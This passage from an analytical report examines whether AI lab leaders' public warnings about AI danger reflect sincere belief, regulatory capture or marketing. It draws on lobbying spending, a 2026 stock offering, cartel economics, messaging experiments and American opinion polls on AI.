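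The election money is easier to interpret because the groups spending it have opposing aims. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. It wants a single national framework for AI and has campaigned against politicians who sponsored state safety laws.

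In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The group supports transparency requirements for frontier developers and export controls on chips, and it opposes overriding state laws unless federal protections are stronger. The gift was about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised by then.

Brockman's money makes more sense as an attempt to keep regulation light than as part of an effort by the labs to get heavy regulation through fear. Anthropic's gift is harder to interpret, because either belief in its own warnings or a wish to burden its rivals could explain it. The export controls would help Anthropic compete with Chinese developers. The transparency rules would apply to Anthropic too, and they are mild enough that no large competitor would have much trouble complying.

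Research on regulatory capture mostly supports the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 expert interviews in January and February 2024 and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, rather than the excessive regulation that Ng and Andreessen describe. Most also did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews predate the fight over SB 1047 and the creation of the industry's super PACs, so the same experts might be more pessimistic now.

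Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. A law that a company wanted therefore doesn't count as capture if the public benefits from it. The definition is hard to apply because the people they interviewed named 14 different goals for regulating AI. Some also worried about rules that favour some goals at the expense of others, which is similar to Gebru's complaint.

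Birhane and colleagues, who use "capture" more broadly, coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. Arguments about catastrophe were not among them. The study does not measure how much capture occurs, and journalists may find a company's fight against a law more newsworthy than its support for one. Still, if fear were the industry's main lobbying tool, arguments about catastrophe should have ranked higher.

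According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, large technology companies have seldom asked for new barriers to competition in recent decades, preferring to exploit existing rules. The paper adds that lawyers, universities and health-care companies might also try to capture such a regulator to protect themselves from AI.

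Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word for another reason, because big business doesn't need to capture regulations it created. California's SB 53 partly supports this, since it resembles what Anthropic had proposed, but an expert report also shaped it.

An accusation of regulatory capture can itself be a lobbying tool. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes how an industry alleges capture to defeat a rule it dislikes, and how this works best on people who already distrust large companies. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that seem to serve the accuser, including statements by Andreessen and LeCun. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun worked for the company that released the best-known American open-weight models.

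### The stock offering

The charge that the warnings are advertising was easiest to make in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The offering was the largest on record. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Amodei had published his call to slow down ten weeks earlier, while the company, as Karpf noted, was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

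The warnings evidently did not scare investors off. It is unclear whether they attracted any, because the company also had a leading model, a fast-growing business and, by Karpf's account, two profitable quarters in a row. A promise to develop products more slowly would also be an odd way to attract investors who want growth, unless they assume the company will never have to slow down. The share price is weak evidence either way, because it fell below $83 within a week but was about 45 per cent above that price by 4 December, according to *Fortune*.

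The warning of existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence that the company was either boasting or confessing. American securities law requires a company to disclose the main risks to its business, and shareholders can sue if it leaves one out, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. The wording does show that Anthropic was willing to repeat what Amodei says in essays in a legal document, where a false statement would have more serious consequences.

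All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to *Fortune*'s report on the company's share structure, but they can do so without giving up control. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock elects most of the board, and a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. If the founders keep their pledge, they are less motivated by money than critics suppose, and may be more motivated by a wish to decide how AI develops.

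Two earlier episodes are a better test than the offering of whether the warnings are advertising. In September Altman played down the Hugging Face breach and stressed the models' superhuman abilities, as Bender and Hanna would expect. Mythos fits their argument less well, because Anthropic kept an impressive model from most customers and officials later made the company withdraw two products.

### The replies

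Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the fullest defence of the warnings. He begins with people who have no commercial interest in them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 per cent or more. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. The risk estimates are guesses, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but a marketing campaign by a few companies would hardly produce so much concern among people they do not employ.

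Others left jobs or risked money to give the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this might cost him $2 million in equity. Hinton shared the Turing Award for deep learning with Yoshua Bengio, who is also alarmed, and Yann LeCun, who is not and now runs his own AI company. Commercial interest hardly explains which of the three are worried, though that does not make LeCun wrong.

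Alexander also shows that some of the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, he worried that developers would neglect safety in a race and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

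This history is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Claude, and Altman's 2015 blog posts are strong evidence that he did not invent his to sell OpenAI's products. Both are weaker evidence of how the two men use those fears now. A sincere belief can still help a company recruit, raise money and explain why it should be in the lead, and an executive who holds it can still choose whichever remedy suits the business. Hedley's story also shows that people at the same company can have quite different motives, so there may be no single answer to what "OpenAI" really believes.

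Some of the rules that lab chiefs have supported would cost their companies money. Amodei's plan to let government block releases would apply first to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Musk endorsed SB 1047 although it would probably have covered xAI. But OpenAI fought that bill, and earlier lobbied the EU to keep its models out of the strictest category. Support for costly rules is therefore a good answer to the charge that Anthropic's warnings serve its commercial interests, but a poor answer to the same charge against OpenAI before 2026.

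The charge that the warnings distract from present harms is less well supported than the others. Senators spent most of Altman's 2023 hearing on present harms, and many state AI bills concerned matters such as deepfakes. Gebru feared that talk of extinction would reduce concern about present harms, but experiments have not found this effect. Her point about companies' priorities is better supported, since OpenAI asked for licences on future systems while it resisted duties on models it was already selling.

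As for shifting responsibility, both leading labs acted before any law required them to. OpenAI paused its largest training run, and Anthropic invited in embedded evaluators. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He asks who will pay them and predicts that many will leave for much better-paid jobs at the labs they assess. If he is right, inviting evaluators in could make a lab look responsible without constraining it much.

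### Whether a slowdown could work like a cartel

Calls to slow down are hard to explain as regulatory capture. The economist Alex Tabarrok made this argument about a pause in a September 2026 blog post, *What Regulatory Capture Actually Looks Like*, and Stigler's model makes it plausible. Airlines on the Civil Aeronautics Board's protected routes kept flying and were shielded from new competitors. A company that had captured its regulator would ask it to stop other people's research rather than its own.

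Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agrees with Tabarrok, his co-blogger, but offers another motive. He thinks that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the world would be best off if their own company won the race, and that none of them trusts the others to win it. In his view, they worry about safety but worry even more about losing. He advises watching the companies' spending on computing power, which was still accelerating while their leaders discussed a slowdown. This test is useful but imperfect, because the same chips also serve existing customers and could run safety experiments.

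Tabarrok's argument does not rebut one version of the commercial charge. Members of a cartel usually increase their profits by agreeing to restrict output, which raises prices, but they can also agree to stop outspending one another on research. Doctorow argues that AI companies lose money on every customer and more with each new generation of models, so a moratorium would rescue them from a race they cannot afford. Anthropic's profitable quarters are evidence against the claim that the business can never be profitable. But even a profitable lab would save a lot of money if it could skip a generation of models without falling behind its competitors.

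Companies have done this in other industries. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case by promising not to make such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned diesel exhaust. The carmakers were holding back a safety technology, whereas the labs say they want to hold back capability so that safety can catch up. But the savings on research would be similar, and a regulator would have to work out which kind of agreement the companies had made.

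Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its design. Suppose one lab's models score 100 on a capability scale and a rival's score 80. A rule that no lab may improve by more than 10 points a year would let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. A cap of 110 would let the rival catch up, and the two would then probably compete on price. The ceiling on intelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed in November resembles the cap. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it holds back whichever lab is ahead. Amodei's "limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress" could take either form, which is a reason to want the details before granting an antitrust waiver.

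A cartel also fails if companies outside it can supply the same product, and with Kimi K3 a Chinese developer had already come close to the frontier. American labs that slowed down alone would lose customers. A purely commercial cartel would therefore be unattractive unless the labs also persuaded Washington to keep Chinese models out of the American market or cut off Chinese developers' supply of chips.

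Cartels also tend to collapse because members cheat in secret. Stigler argued in a 1964 paper on oligopoly that collusion depends on how easily companies can detect one another's price cuts. Embedded evaluators would solve the same problem for the labs, since they could confirm that nobody was secretly training a better model. The checks that make a safety agreement trustworthy would also make a cartel more stable, which is a reason to have government supervise the agreement, publish its terms and set an end date. Hanley and Rao consider the requested exemption a ruse, but they do not oppose safety talks as such and want rules for how to conduct them.

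### Motive and truth

Even if Altman had asked for licensing purely to hurt his competitors, that would not change how dangerous his models are. An executive's motive affects only how much weight to give his word. It matters most for claims that nobody else can check, such as Amodei's claim that AI was drastically speeding up AI research. It matters much less for the Hugging Face breach, because METR investigated it and the victim could examine its own systems.

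The same caution applies to people who deny the danger. Huang sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and Andreessen's firm invests in companies that regulation might burden. Most industries with a dangerous product have played the danger down, as tobacco companies did for decades, so an admission from inside the industry deserves more credence than a denial. Self-interest can most easily shape the policies that insiders propose alongside the admission. A legislator can believe Amodei about the danger and still exempt small developers from the rules he proposes, or pay evaluators from public funds so that they do not depend on Anthropic.

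## Evidence on whether warnings move voters and legislators

Lab leaders' warnings can change policy only if voters or officials respond to them. Experiments provide the best evidence of whether they do, because researchers can show a message to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups' responses. Polls measure public opinion, but they can't separate the effect of one warning from the effects of other news.

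### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. In 2024 they recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States, for three online experiments. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

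Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter. The table shows how the answers of people who had read about extinction differed from those of the control group. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for a few to look true by chance. Only the figures with an asterisk remained statistically significant after they corrected for this.

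| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If extinction stories distracted people, the last three rows should show clear falls. Only one figure is negative, and the researchers did not find that fall again when they repeated the test with 4,800 new participants. The stories did raise participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

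This is good evidence about individuals, but an institution can neglect a problem that all its members care about. For example, a committee whose members all care about hiring software might still spend its only hearing of the month on loss of control. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how such stories affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

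Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to get the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such campaigns have not produced sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that has a practical interest in learning which messages work but also has its own message to promote. But their conclusion fits what Hoes and Gilardi found about people's priorities.

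### Emails to state legislators

Legislators are harder to study than the public because they seldom answer surveys. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) instead worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him.

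The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control group, expert information raised this engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the basic email, 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the story.

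Legislators' offices were as interested in AI's ethical side as in its economic side. This was true of both parties, according to the researchers' summary (LSE, 2024). Legislatures with more professional staff and resources responded more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

The results suggest that a lab leader who describes a vivid incident could get legislators' attention as easily as one who presents test data. But clicking a link carries none of the political risk of voting for a safety bill, which can lose a legislator donors and allies. The emails also presented AI as an economic or ethical issue, so the experiment doesn't show how offices would respond to a warning about losing control of AI.

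### Who gives the warning

Neither experiment isolates the effect of a warning coming from a chief executive. Hoes and Gilardi varied the content of the headlines but not the speaker, and the Schiffs' emails all came from one think tank. The results therefore don't show whether Altman persuades people more than Geoffrey Hinton does, or whether people discount Altman's warnings once they learn what he stands to gain.

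Older research on persuasion gives some idea of what to expect. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether anyone could build a nuclear submarine, named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* as its source. Students changed their minds more when they trusted the source, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that even a convicted criminal could be persuasive if he argued against his own interest, in this case for giving prosecutors more power.

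A lab chief who calls his own product dangerous may be more persuasive if the audience believes the warning could hurt his interests. That advantage disappears if they accept David Sacks's view that the warnings are a strategy for capturing regulators.

Researchers could directly test whether the speaker matters by giving everyone the same paragraph about losing control of AI and attributing it at random to a chief executive, an academic, a former employee or a politician. They would also tell half of each group what the speaker might gain from regulation. They could then ask about support for a specific rule, such as mandatory testing, because people can become more worried without supporting any particular remedy.

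### Polls before and after September 2026

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast before Amodei and Altman said so that September. Three polls with similar questions give no sign that the two men's warnings increased the number. The polls are Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), an Economist poll by YouGov (2026), and an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

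| Interviews in 2026 | Source | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Democrats saying too fast | Republicans saying too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | – | – |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | 77% | 68% |
| 24–28 September | Labow | 64% | 27% | 8% | 76% | 54% |

The pollsters used different samples and wording, and 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, so the fall from 71 to 64 per cent doesn't mean that the warnings reassured people. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported another poll on 16 September in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

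Comparisons within one pollster's series are safer, and they show little change. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53 per cent at the end of September. Gallup (2026) found a larger, earlier shift. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, close to its 2023 level. Semafor reported this rise by the end of July, before Altman and Amodei called for a slowdown.

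In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 voters agreed with the extinction statement that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement a year later, so the result depends heavily on who is asked.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Given four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a poll that ended on 20 September, in which 55 per cent called slowing AI development a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing.

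Americans had wanted caution for some time. In a May 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 per cent said companies should create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if this delayed breakthroughs (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). That October, a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. Early in 2026, 65 per cent, including majorities of both parties, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that government had done too little to regulate AI.

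The international part of Amodei's plan had less support. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51 per cent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, compared with four in ten Republicans.

### The parties move apart

In 2023, 45 per cent of conservatives and 42 per cent of liberals worried about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals' concern has since risen to 61 per cent, while conservatives' has barely changed, at 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious in a separate poll from 18 to 21 September 2026.

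If the labs' warnings had persuaded people regardless of politics, conservatives' concern should have risen too. The warnings may have persuaded only liberals, or they may have affected both groups, with Republican leaders' enthusiasm for AI cancelling the effect among conservatives. Liberals' concern may instead have grown because they distrust a president who promotes the technology, whatever lab chiefs said.

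About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. A politician of either party could therefore support human control without much risk, but disagreement would begin with the details of a bill.

### Why one speech can't explain a change in the polls

The share of Americans who told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was harming society rose from 36 per cent in August 2026 to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. Amodei's essay and Altman's posts came out the week before the September poll, but the rise may only reflect sampling error. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin for the difference between the two polls is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, which is more than the 3-point rise.

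Even a larger change would have several possible causes. By the September poll, Americans had heard about the Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation, both of which Reuters mentions. Trump had called the danger a hoax, customers had sued the labs, and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of all these events.

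The Reuters poll also found that 69 per cent of respondents had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development. Comparing them with the other respondents would not isolate the effect of those calls, because people who follow AI news have probably also heard about the hacking, and some follow it because they were already worried. Researchers could instead use a survey that was already under way on 12 September to compare answers from just before and just after Amodei's essay. That would remove the effect of slower influences such as the election campaign, though not of the resignation a few days earlier.

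### Trust in the companies

Americans largely agree with the lab leaders about the danger but do not trust them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24 per cent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent had not so much, and 45 per cent had none. The distrust began before that month's warnings. In May, 78 per cent told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to "give themselves more power". The same share thought the companies wanted to replace human workers, though 71 per cent also thought they wanted scientific and medical advances.

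In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. More people may therefore be receptive to Altman's warning about concentrated power than to his warning about loss of control, but they are likely to see his company as one of the dangers.

Lab chiefs' warnings can still be effective when people distrust them. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and its makers are untrustworthy has two reasons to want outside testing. In the Reuters poll, 73 per cent said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Distrust is a bigger problem for proposals that leave the companies in charge, such as the White House accord, or that let them agree privately on how fast to develop AI.

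### What legislators do with the warnings

OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks politicians move fast once they see what voters want. But Congress had still not regulated frontier AI by September 2026, despite long-standing majority support, perhaps partly because few people vote on the issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

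Voters also had no obvious party to reward for acting on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

Researchers have studied officials' own opinions much less. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites only one earlier survey of American policymakers on the subject, which asked 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to learn how AI policy might become partisan.

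Counting how often legislators quote lab chiefs, and for what purpose, would provide more direct evidence of influence. The examples from 2023 to 2026 are too few to give a rate, but they show politicians using the same executives to support opposite positions. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Gottheimer cited the executives' warnings while calling for mandatory rules. Ted Cruz drew an argument against prior approval from Altman, and JD Vance treated incumbents' requests for safety rules as a reason to distrust those rules.

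Blumenthal and Cruz used Altman to support positions they already held, and Gottheimer gave more weight to that summer's hacking incidents. A politician who had opposed safety rules, then supported them and named a lab chief as the reason, would be better evidence that a warning changed a politician's mind. Lindsey Graham's interest in a licensing agency in 2023 comes fairly close, though Altman may not have prompted it.
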